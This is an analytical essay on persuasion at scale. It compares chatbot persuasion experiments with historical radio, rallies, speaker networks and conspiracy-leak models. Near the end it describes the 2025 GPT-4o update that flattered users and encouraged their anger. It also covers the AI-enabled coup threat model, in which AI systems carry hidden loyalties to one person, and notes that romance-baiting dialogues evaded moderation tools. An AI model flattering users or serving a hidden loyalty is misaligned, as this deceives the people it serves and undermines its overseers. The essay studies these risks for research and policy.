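In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what it would cost to persuade one American voter with a chatbot. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as the kind of videos that political campaigns use. In the experiment with a follow-up survey five weeks later, both had raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points.

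The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms, first offering no payment and then $1, and calculated the price of recruiting through Prolific. For comparison, they estimated the cost of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta ads | $3.68 | $74 |
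| Chatbot, paid volunteers from Meta ads | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific workers | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube ads | $0.05 | $100 |

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives the range for chatbots as $48 to $75, citing the journal version of the paper.

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all of the $3.68 spent on each conversation went on getting somebody to talk, so a free model would have cut the cost per persuaded voter only from $74 to $73. AI is much cheaper than a human who holds the same conversation. The British canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments earned £140 an hour, so 14 minutes of talk costs about £33. But the campaigns in this comparison avoid that expense by showing people an ad instead.

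Even the modest saving over ads depends on the questionable assumption that ads keep only 1% of their effect outside an experiment while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. People in a survey experiment have to watch the video ad, but people at home may ignore it, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the ad's effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have tiny effects. If ads kept 14% of their effect, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

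Making the chatbot more persuasive would help more than making it cheaper, since doubling its effect would halve the cost per persuaded voter. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They measured this immediately after the conversation and published no new estimate of cost. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49, but the campaign would still have to find voters willing to talk.

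### Searching for rare people

The invented city gives a reason to doubt that cheap conversations would multiply graver harms than scams, such as recruitment into violence. A hundred times as many conversations there produced less than three times as many victims, because the people the scammer had previously ignored were, by assumption, the hardest to persuade. Extremist recruiters presumably also start with their best prospects, so they would get diminishing returns too.

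However, an average can hide a few people who are very easy to persuade. In the city's largest group, the average chance of paying is 0.01% across 900,000 people. They may all be equally and very slightly vulnerable, or 90 of them may be willing to fall for almost anything while the rest would never pay. The scammer can't tell in advance which is true. If a conversation cost 10 cents, it would be profitable to talk to all 900,000, and the scammer would reach any such people, who had been safe only because nobody had time to look for them.

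In Herley's model, people differ in this all-or-nothing way, and the model implies that cheap conversations matter most when susceptible people are rarest. Suppose the scammer from the earlier example, whose net gain is nine times the cost of an attempt, cuts that cost a hundredfold. If one person in a hundred is susceptible, the share of susceptible people worth pursuing rises from 34% to about 99%, less than a threefold increase. If only one in 100,000 is susceptible, a population of 200 million has 2,000 susceptible people. At the old cost, the expected number worth pursuing is 0.02, so in practice the scammer finds nobody. At the new cost it is about 100, but finding them takes more than 50,000 fruitless conversations. These last calculations aren't in Herley's paper, but they follow from its formulas.

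Herley thought very rare targets were fairly safe for another reason. A scammer needs many examples to learn to recognise them, and can get those examples only by finding victims. This protection weakens when each conversation costs little, because an operator can talk to huge numbers of people almost at random and learn from the few successes.

How much this matters depends on who can do the harm. Suppose a persuader wants an employee of an AI company with 5,000 staff to leak a model. At 34 conversations a day, one human could talk to every employee in about 150 working days, if they all agreed. The cost of conversation was never much of an obstacle there, and searching through millions of other people wouldn't help. But almost anyone can commit a lone act of violence, so a persuader who wanted one could search a whole country.

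Searching a whole country for receptive people is hard to do in secret. Herley noted in a 2016 paper that attacks on millions of people alert defenders and attract competitors. An open invitation to violence, sent to 200 million people, would reach the police almost at once. A careful persuader would start with friendly conversation and bring up violence only with the few who seemed receptive, as romance-baiting scammers wait weeks before mentioning investments. Automatic filters might miss this approach. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues, and the tools correctly detected none of them because the messages were just friendly.

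This argument applies a model of fraud to much more serious acts. Nobody knows how many people a patient stranger could talk into violence, and the number may be close to zero. Fraud victims think they are making money or helping someone they love, but a person who agrees to hurt others usually knows what they are agreeing to.

Human persuaders have also had ways to find the few people open to their message without talking to everyone. A Nigerian email scammer, for example, writes one email and waits for the few who believe it to answer. Sects and extremist parties could do the same with pamphlets and radio programmes, and talk at length only with people who responded. But this method misses people who would laugh at the pamphlet and might still have joined after a long talk with someone who answered their objections.

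## Reach: broadcasting reached millions but could not answer back

A pamphlet may miss some good prospects, but its author can send it to people he will never meet. Print, and later radio and television, removed most of the limit on reach long before AI, but they did not allow dialogue between the persuader and the audience.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 public appearances by Adolf Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, before crowds totaling at least 4.5 million people. One person would need about thirteen working lives to hold a 14-minute conversation with each of them. The results achieved by past persuaders with mass audiences give some idea of how much reach helps without dialogue.

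### How a small advantage wins a large audience

Very few persuaders get a mass audience. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the American economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a few performers can take most of a market even if they are only slightly better than the rest. His model requires that customers not accept quantity in place of quality, since ten dull sermons don't add up to one good one. It also requires that serving one more customer cost the performer almost nothing, as with a recording or a broadcast.

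Suppose two preachers each have a church with 500 seats, and everyone in the area finds one of them slightly better. People who can't get a seat in the better preacher's church go to the other one, so both preach to 500. If both preach on the radio at the same hour instead, everyone can hear the better one, who could end up with nearly the whole audience. In Rosen's model, a star's income rises faster than their talent because a better performer attracts more customers and can also charge each of them more.

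This fits the experiments with debaters and canvassers, in which persuaders within the same group hardly differed. People who are almost equally persuasive in conversation can still have very unequal influence if one of them can broadcast.

Rosen wrote about talent, but position can also bring a large audience. In a country with one radio station, whoever controls the station gets the audience, even if they have no talent for speaking. Rosen's model also covers only how many people listen, so we need other evidence to know how many of them change their minds.

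### Speeches to 4.5 million people

Hitler's speeches are a good place to look for a strong effect on voters. He campaigned far more than his rivals, using loudspeakers and, from 1932, an aeroplane. Many German states had banned him from speaking in public because they thought him dangerous. His party's share of the vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

Hitler chose his stops carefully, preferring populous areas, where the Nazis tended to do worse, so Selb and Munzert couldn't directly compare the places he visited with the rest. Instead, for each election, they estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties, using the number of voters, the party's previous result, the distance to the nearest airfield and other factors. Where they could, they paired a visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and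 compared how the vote changed in the two. They counted a county as visited if its main town lay within 10 kilometres of a speech. They left out the close neighbours of visited counties, in case people had travelled to hear him.

Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches, positive or negative, were smaller than 1% of eligible voters, and hardly any differed significantly from zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, the estimated effect of his speeches on their vote was negative. Bigger crowds and repeated visits made no noticeable difference.

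The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. President Hindenburg, who barely campaigned, had limited the campaign to six days. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances all over the country, as many as five in a day. These speeches do seem to have won him votes, though far too few to beat Hindenburg.

The study's main weakness is that nobody knows which voters attended. The counties had about 41 million eligible voters, so even if nobody went twice, the estimated crowds amount to roughly one voter in nine over six years. A speech could have swayed the people in the hall a good deal and still barely changed the county's result.

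The study also measures what a visit from Hitler added to everything else the party was doing, including meetings by its district and regional speakers. Selb and Munzert accept that if his speeches brought in money and members, or made the whole party look energetic, a comparison between counties would miss much of the benefit. But the party rose about as fast in the counties he skipped, so hearing him in person probably did not win most of its voters. Selb and Munzert point instead to mass unemployment, weak institutions and a public that had lost faith in the established parties.

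### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

Radio could reach people who would never go to a rally. German stations avoided politics until 1929, when the government began using them to broadcast political news and speeches in its own favour. It kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his party took over the stations. He had never had access to radio before, and he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

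In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used these changes to estimate how radio affected the Nazi vote. They calculated each district's signal strength from the location and power of the transmitters, and compared how the vote changed in places with better and worse reception.

| Election | Who controlled the radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
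|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The democratic government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Neither effect is huge, but an extra four points in 1930 would have put the Nazis close behind the Social Democrats, who won 24.5%.

The government's broadcasts seem to have achieved more per listener than the Nazis' did. Assuming four voters listened to each licensed radio, Adena and colleagues estimate that the government's broadcasts changed the behaviour of 36.8% of their audience in 1930, and the Nazis' changed that of 9.8% in 1933. The comparison isn't quite fair to the Nazi campaign, which was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who were less likely to own a radio. It is also easier to put people off a party than to make them vote for it, because people who are put off can simply not vote.

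Once the Nazis had full control of the country, the effect of their broadcasts depended heavily on who was listening. For the later 1930s, Adena and colleagues looked at antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and at deportations of Jews before 1942, which often began when a neighbour denounced somebody. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength was associated with 22% more letters and 21% more deportations. In towns that had carried out pogroms during the Black Death, nearly 600 years earlier, the effects were 2.6 to 3.8 times as large. In towns that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a stronger signal was associated with 45% fewer letters and 28% fewer deportations.

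The same propaganda apparently made some towns crueller and others less willing to co-operate. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who could tell the broadcasts were false thought worse of the regime for making them. A speaker who can't hear the audience has no way to notice this reaction in time to change the speech.

Engineers put the transmitters where they would reach the most people, so places with good reception were already more urban and differed in other ways too, which could explain the apparent effect of radio. Adena and colleagues adjusted for many of these differences and found that signal strength was almost never linked to election results from before radio turned political. The best evidence that radio itself mattered is that the effect reversed when control of the radio changed, which a fixed difference between town and country wouldn't easily produce. This isn't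 conclusive, since districts where the Nazis had made smaller gains by 1932 may have had more room to catch up in 1933.

### A priest without a state behind him

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from the suburbs of Detroit, had tens of millions of American radio listeners in the 1930s and held no public office. He supported President Roosevelt at first and then turned against him. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021), the economist Tianyi Wang compared counties where terrain made Coughlin's programme come in more or less clearly.

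Counties with better reception gave Roosevelt a smaller share of the vote in 1936. They were also more likely to have a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and they bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. As in Germany, signal strength measures only who could have listened. Hills may also affect a county's politics in other ways, such as through farming or isolation.

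Still, if Wang is right, a broadcaster could have some effect without government backing. But Coughlin's candidate in 1936, William Lemke, won only about 2% of the vote, and Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. Coughlin seems to have turned some listeners against Roosevelt without persuading many of them to vote for Lemke.

### Radio during the Rwandan genocide

The deadliest case is Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station that called for violence against Rwanda's Tutsi minority in 1994. The genocide killed an estimated 800,000 to 1 million people. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station.

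The method depends on Rwanda's hills, which left some villages in the line of sight of one of the two transmitters and others out of it (Blattman, 2010, *Don't believe in propaganda?*). Yanagizawa-Drott used prosecutions for genocide crimes to measure how many people in each village had taken part. In an early version of the work, going from no reception to full reception raised violence by civilians by 65% and organised violence by 77%.

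Those figures can be consistent with a total of only 10% if few places had good reception. If full reception raised violence by 70%, and average reception across the country was 16% of full, the station would account for about 10% of the total violence. This rough check ignores any effect on villages out of range. On these estimates, the transmitters' limited range may have reduced the harm more than any weakness in the message did.

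Gordon Danning disputes the estimate in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, arguing that living within range of a station is a poor measure of listening to it unless researchers know a lot about people's listening habits. Some villagers in range will have had no radio or preferred other programmes, and some out of range may have heard the station elsewhere. If people in range hardly listened more than anyone else, something other than the broadcasts must explain why their villages were more violent. Danning announced his article on the website of FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, under the title *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*.

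The political scientist Scott Straus rejected the usual view of RTLM as a primary cause of the genocide, according to an abstract in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide*. He studied the timing and content of the broadcasts and who could have heard them, interviewed perpetrators, and concluded that the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence already around them. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* found this plausible and pointed out that Yanagizawa-Drott's kind of estimate can't disprove it. All the villages in the data were in a country where the state backed the killing, so the data can't show what the same broadcasts would have done in a peaceful one.

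### When reach worked

In these four cases, reach alone often had little effect. Hitler's speeches added almost nothing to his party's vote while he was in opposition, and Coughlin's millions of listeners did not follow him in supporting Lemke. Broadcasting did the most damage where a violent state backed it and many listeners already hated the target.

State backing can't be the whole explanation, because the Weimar government's broadcasts against extremists seem to have worked better per listener than the Nazi ones that followed. Broadcasts may instead work best when nobody else can reply. In both 1930 and 1933, one side had the German radio nearly to itself, and Hitler's speeches worked best in the one election where his main opponent stayed at home. Coughlin, by contrast, faced a president who was also very good on the radio. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. They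 also come from a period when radio was new, and later audiences may have learned to discount it.

Broadcasting also has an advantage over private conversation, because people who hear a popular station can assume that their neighbours hear it too. This matters to someone deciding whether to join an attack, which is much safer if others join in and the authorities won't punish anyone. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa 2009), a draft of the Rwandan study, modelled the broadcasts as a public signal about the value of violence. In the published version, Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the broadcasts caused more militia violence by spreading participation to neighbouring villages than by influencing the villages that could hear them.

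In Germany, the broadcasts can't have worked only through this kind of signal. A message that merely told people they could attack Jews safely would not have reduced denunciations in friendly towns. Some listeners must have changed their opinions, in one direction or the other. But if much of the harm in Rwanda came from people knowing what others had heard, a million private conversations with a chatbot would not fully replace one radio station.

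### What conversation adds

None of this shows how much more these persuaders would have achieved if they could have answered each listener. The best evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiments with nearly 77,000 British participants mentioned earlier. Participants rated a political statement before and after a conversation with one of 19 AI models, as they did in the later contest with the debaters. These conversations with AI averaged nine minutes and seven turns.

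In two of the three experiments, some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model, with no chance to reply. Conversation beat the message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5, which made it 41% and 52% more persuasive. These percentages imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. So roughly two-thirds of the effect didn't need a conversation at all. (Smaller studies had found less of a difference between the two formats.)

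The comparison is also confounded because nine minutes of conversation contain more material than 200 words. The extra effect could come from answering people's objections or just from telling them more.

Across the persuasion strategies in the study, each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. At that rate, a conversation would need about ten more claims than the written message to explain a gap of three points, but the average conversation contained only 5.6. That suggests the exchange itself explains part of the gap. This evidence is weak because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model, and the link between claims and persuasion may not be causal. A better test would compare a conversation with a written message of the same length that contains the same facts.

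We can be more confident about personalisation. The researchers tried three methods, and none added as much as one point. They gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained models on conversations labelled with people's views, age, gender, party and other details. They also trained a second model to use the same details to pick whichever of several possible replies seemed most likely to persuade that person.

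| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The instruction to use facts and evidence increased persuasion about five times as much as personalisation did. Two techniques that depend on close attention to the listener did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences.

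However, a model without personal details could still read what the participant typed and respond to it. The 0.4 points measure what a persuader gains from knowing something about the listener beforehand, not what it gains from listening and replying. A doctor who has read your file may do only slightly better than one who hasn't, as long as both let you describe your symptoms.

### Reach and dialogue together

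AI persuaders are new in that they can combine reach with dialogue. For a century, broadcasters have been able to add a listener at almost no cost, but each additional conversation has taken somebody's time. Rosen's second condition therefore held for speeches and books but not for conversations. With software, it holds for conversations too, apart from a few cents of computing. If one company's chatbot were slightly more persuasive than its rivals', that company could end up holding most of the persuasive conversations in a country, much as the slightly better preacher took over the radio audience.

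How much more harm this allows is less clear. If a conversation is about 50% more persuasive than a written message, a persuader who replaces messages with conversations gains only if enough people agree to talk. By the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the persuader breaks even when about 66% to 71% as many people talk as would have read the message. The added persuasiveness would help a campaign, but the gain is much smaller than that from speaking on national radio instead of in one church.

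For ordinary political opinions, people mostly don't seem to need different arguments from one another. Many share the same few objections, so a leaflet that answers the ten most common ones will satisfy most readers. Similarly, an answer to one caller on a radio phone-in also answers every listener with the same question. The case for treating AI persuaders as something new tends to depend on each person needing different arguments, which would make it more important to combine broadcasting's reach with the ability to answer back.

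The same broadcasts won over some of the German towns and put off others. This is an argument for dividing an audience into segments rather than for tailoring messages to individuals, because a propagandist would have needed only two versions of the programme to avoid putting off either kind of town, and a regional station could have provided them.

Private conversation makes it easier to exploit differences between audiences. A politician who promises farmers higher grain prices and workers cheaper bread risks having both promises reported in the same newspaper. A chatbot could make each promise only to the group that wants it, and nobody would notice the conflict unless the two groups compared what they had been told.

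Answering people individually probably matters most when they have a personal reason to resist, such as a recruit whose brother has warned him about the group, or a fraud victim who remembers losing money before. Broadcasts can't respond to these reasons, and a nine-minute chat about British policy with a paid volunteer is a poor test of whether AI could. The historical record has no case of AI doing so, and when the 2025 experiments appeared in *Science*, AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reported little evidence that anyone was using AI for malicious persuasion at scale.

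## Lieutenants and copies: spreading one will through many speakers

Before AI, a leader who wanted to answer people's doubts in a thousand towns on the same evening had to send a thousand lieutenants, and any of them could change the message, stay home or go to the police.

### Four minutes at the cinema

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its government set up the Committee on Public Information to win support for the war. One branch, the Four Minute Men, sent local volunteers to give short speeches in cinemas during the intermission. The committee's *Complete Report* (1920) claims 75,000 speakers, 755,190 speeches and a total audience of 314 million over 18 months.

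The country had about 103 million people, so the total counts many listeners several times. The branches reported 505,190 speeches and 202 million listeners, and the Committee estimated the rest. (History Matters, a website on American history, gives 7.5 million speeches, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) The Committee was judging its own work, and it did not measure whether the speeches changed anyone's mind.

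At four minutes each, the speeches add up to about 50,000 hours. One person talking for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would have needed 25 years to give them all. The volunteers did it in 18 months because they could speak in thousands of places at once. The speakers at lodges and trade unions were also mostly members themselves, so they could draw on trust that a stranger from Washington would have lacked.

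To keep the message uniform, officials in Washington chose each topic, such as a war loan or saving food, and sent the local chairmen a bulletin with the main arguments and a sample speech. Volunteers wrote their own speeches but stayed within those limits so that the original message would not be "lost in transmission through the speaker". A new chairman needed written endorsements from three prominent citizens, such as bankers or businessmen.

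All this cost the government about $100,000, or 13 cents a speech. The volunteers and local donors covered other expenses, which the Committee put at $2.6 million. So a popular cause could get lieutenants very cheaply. But the Four Minute Men offered little dialogue, because four minutes left no time for questions.

### A correspondence course for Nazi speakers

The Nazi party trained its speakers for audiences that answered back. In 1928 Fritz Reinhardt, a former business school director, began teaching public speaking by post from a Bavarian village. According to *Mail-order demagogues* (O Broin, 2016), he claimed to have trained 6,000 speakers by 1933. Far fewer may have been useful. In May 1930, by his own count, 2,300 people had taken or were taking the course, but only 600 had spoken in public and only 100 had done so more than 30 times. Even so, the rival Social Democrats had trained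 just 203 speakers in eight years at their Berlin school before the First World War.

The course took a year. Students learned a model speech of 34 paragraphs, four paragraphs at a time, and rehearsed it for more than 100 hours before giving it in front of a local party leader. By the end they had four two-hour speeches ready and had performed at least 30 times. Reinhardt made them follow his line of reasoning in their own dialect, with examples from their own district, and did not let them recite his text.

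Reinhardt also made his students write answers to hostile questions, which he corrected and circulated. After each meeting, speakers filled in a form about the attendance and any attacks by opponents. When a Social Democrat, Wilhelm Hoegner, warned in a speech that the Nazis would destroy the trade unions and ignore the law, Reinhardt sent his students an abridged text with a reply after every paragraph. If a man in a village hall then repeated one of Hoegner's points, the speaker could give him a prepared answer in his own accent, which no radio speaker could have done.

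The party's newspaper reported 20,000 meetings in 1928 and 54,000 in two weeks before the presidential election of 1932. It had reason to exaggerate, and some meetings achieved little. A speaker near Munich in June 1931 had 30 listeners, 25 of whom were already party members. *Nazi History in Starnberg, Part II* (Buchner, 1938), a party memoir, describes a nervous first speech that lasted two hours and drew 30 people from a village of 800.

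O Broin believes the Nazi party could not have won more than a third of the electorate without the school, though earlier historians dismissed the school as primitive. The Nazi vote rose about as fast in counties where Hitler never spoke. Lesser speakers could explain that rise, but mass unemployment could explain it equally well.

Gellately (2020), in *Hitler's true believers*, writes that Reinhardt and Heinrich Himmler, who then helped to run the party's propaganda, wanted to use the school to control what speakers said. They only partly succeeded. In July 1930 a local branch wrote to ask Himmler for the party's position on antisemitism, and he scolded it for not having obtained the official material. A police informant reported that most of Reinhardt's local leaders ignored many of his orders because there were so many.

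The official material wasn't purely Hitler's message either. Hitler had left much of the party's economic policy vague, so Reinhardt filled the gap with his own views. His material favored keeping heavy industry in private hands and left out what the party's left wing wanted. Reinhardt's students may have sounded alike, but they were partly repeating his views. Joseph Goebbels, who ran a competing propaganda department, then started publishing his own material for speakers, although Reinhardt held the official right to do so.

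### How much of the message arrives

The economist Oliver Williamson described this problem with a simple model in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. If the leader and everyone below have s subordinates each, then after k handovers there are s^k people at the bottom, and

**share of the leader's intention that arrives = α^k**

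Take a leader with ten subordinates, who have ten each, who again have ten each. That makes 1,000 speakers after three handovers. If 90% of the intention survives each one, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% arrives. The result depends heavily on α:

| Survives each handover | 10 speakers (1 handover) | 1,000 speakers (3) | 1,000,000 speakers (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 53% |
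| 70% | 70% | 34% | 12% |

Williamson took the idea partly from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain. In one, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had each copied the previous version (recounted in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). People in such chains often thought they had passed on everything important. So even completely loyal lieutenants lose part of a message, and those with aims of their own presumably lose more.

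A leader could try to supervise people more closely by giving everyone only five subordinates. But reaching 1,000 speakers would then take five handovers, and each handover would have to preserve about 94% of the intention to match the 73% above.

Control loss alone is not a reason to keep a movement small. A thousand speakers who each deliver 73% of what the leader wants achieve as much as about 730 perfect ones, far more than ten speakers at 90%. Firms in Williamson's model stop growing because they pay full wages for work that is less and less useful to the owner, a problem that a movement of unpaid volunteers doesn't have. But the model treats the missing 27% as wasted effort. If speakers used it to work against the leader, the net benefit would fall to 46% of what the leader wants.

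Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, notes that Williamson assumed control loss without explaining where it comes from, and that later economists haven't fully explained it either. Using a single α for every kind of control is also too simple. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, found that control over results passed down through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people behaved hardly passed down at all. Similarly, it was easier for Reinhardt to check that a student gave four speeches a month than to check what the student said.

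Both organisations also had a way to protect the wording. Each Four Minute Man received the bulletin as Washington had printed it, however many chairmen had handled it on the way, so only the speaker could garble it. Printing had made it easy to copy the text, but not to copy a person who could answer questions about it.

### The chance that somebody talks

Lieutenants also learn things that a leader may want to hide. That hardly mattered to the Four Minute Men, but it matters to a fraudster or somebody planning a coup. Suppose each of N people has a chance p of revealing the secret in any one year. If they all act independently, the chance that it comes out within t years is

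**1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)**

With p = 1%, 100 people and five years, this gives more than 99%. With only five people it gives 22%.

Nobody knows the value of p. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate it from three scandals that insiders had exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave values of p from about 4 to 250 in a million per person per year. At those rates, a secret kept by 100 people would have a 0.2% to 11.5% chance of coming out within five years. The near-certainty in the first calculation therefore depends on a p about 40 times his highest estimate.

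Grimes deliberately chose numbers that made secrets look easy to keep. For example, he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about the surveillance. If only 300 did, his estimate of p for that case should be 100 times as high. But he used only secrets that came out, which pushes the estimates up. He thinks p is probably higher for most conspiracies than his figures.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is not convinced that they do, because nobody can count the secrets that people have kept successfully. He adds that a plot can be exposed without failing, because it needs to stay hidden only until it has worked, and people often don't believe a confession. The Tuskegee experiment went on for 25 years after penicillin was known to work against syphilis, and its exposure in 1972 came far too late for many of the men.

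The paper also contained a mathematical mistake, which readers discussed in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). When the number of conspirators fell over time, Grimes's equation allowed the chance that the secret had already come out to fall too, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time. He says the conclusions stand because they rested on a constant number of conspirators. That seems right, and the guesses about p are a bigger weakness. (His equation also differs slightly from the simpler one above. With 100 people, five years and p = 1%, it gives 96%.)

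A later paper that uses the corrected model, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, again treats leaks as independent events. But lieutenants share beliefs, watch one another and face the same punishments. If all 100 always made the same choice, they would count as one person, and the chance of exposure over five years would fall from over 99% to 5%. A close-knit sect is presumably nearer to that extreme than a government department is.

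### People who can refuse

Lieutenants restrain leaders in other ways too. They can refuse orders, as Soviet special forces did in August 1991 when coup leaders wanted them to storm the Russian parliament building. They can defect to a rival and take their followers with them. They also compete with each other over resources or over who will succeed the leader. By September 1917 more than a dozen American organisations were running national speakers' bureaus and competing for the same people, so the Committee on Public Information had to set up a new division to coordinate them.

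None of this is reliable. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the bad forensic work before he exposed it. The most harmful leaders were also, almost by definition, those whose lieutenants mostly obeyed, so replacing those lieutenants might have made little difference. It would help someone whose plan would otherwise have failed because people refused to take part. We know less about those cases because many of them ended too early to be recorded.

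Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seized power in the past needed many people to co-operate, including soldiers and officials, and that AI systems able to do those jobs would remove that need. A head of state or company could openly deploy AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could hide a loyalty in a system that seemed to serve everyone, and that system might pass that loyalty on to the models it helped to build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

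Seizing a country takes force, and software can't arrest a minister. There is good reason to doubt that AI could replace an entire army soon, because that would require a great many robots or autonomous weapons, which people would notice. Until then, human soldiers could still refuse or fight back. But past coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

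Another objection is that AI systems can refuse too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build systems that won't help with a coup. If this worked, it could restrain a leader more than lieutenants did, since every copy would refuse and nobody could bribe or threaten them one by one. But whoever controls the training could also remove the refusal from every copy. A leader's opponents may also have access to equally good systems, which is why the three researchers want governments and companies to share access to the strongest ones.

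People would still have to install a hidden loyalty, and any of them could reveal it. But there might be only five of them instead of 100, which in the earlier example cuts the chance of exposure from over 99% to 22%.

The machines needed to replace soldiers barely exist, but chatbots can already hold a conversation, stick to an argument and answer objections, which is what replacing Reinhardt's students requires. A leader who still needed human soldiers could use copies for nearly all the talking, including the talking needed to keep the soldiers loyal.

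### One edit, hundreds of millions of users

Reinhardt's 6,000 students would have spent a total of 600,000 hours rehearsing their first speeches. An AI model also takes a long time to train, but its developer trains it only once, and every copy starts with the same abilities. Changing what the copies do can also be quick.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, praised poor ideas, encouraged users' anger and supported impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

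OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. Some of the company's testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so the company released it.

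Late on 27 April, OpenAI edited the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. No human organisation of comparable size could have changed its behaviour, or changed it back, nearly as fast, and Reinhardt had to post his corrections and hope that his students read them.

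Human speakers, on the other hand, can correct their own mistakes. A Four Minute Man whose joke offended the audience could drop it the following night without asking Washington. The copies of GPT-4o had no way to compare conversations and detect that they were all flattering people, so OpenAI had to correct them after users complained. Central correction is useful only if the people in charge want to fix the problem, and in a deliberate campaign those people would have caused it. It is also impossible for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take those copies back.

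The flattery was accidental and so obvious that users soon shared examples of it online. Someone trying to influence people could make a much smaller change, such as a slight bias on one political question. That might go unnoticed for months, although it would presumably influence each listener less.

### Do copies act as one?

The same update gives a reason to doubt that identical copies would spread a single message. A model that flatters everyone will tell a butcher and a vegetarian that each is right about meat. OpenAI had changed every copy in the same way, but the change would have pushed people further in whatever direction their beliefs already leaned.

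A copy's output depends on its training and instructions, which the operator controls, but also on chance and on everything the user has written. The copies in the debating experiments, for instance, followed instructions about length only loosely. If a user argues back, a copy that tends to agree with users may give way.

If every conversation starts afresh, such changes disappear when it ends. But a long relationship depends on keeping a record of the listener. After a year, a copy that has been comforting a widow and a copy that has been arguing with a student have the same training but very different records to read before each reply. The operator could wipe those records to make the copies behave alike again, but would then lose the relationships. Copies are therefore most likely to diverge when an AI persuader can keep a long relationship with each listener, which no broadcaster can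 do.

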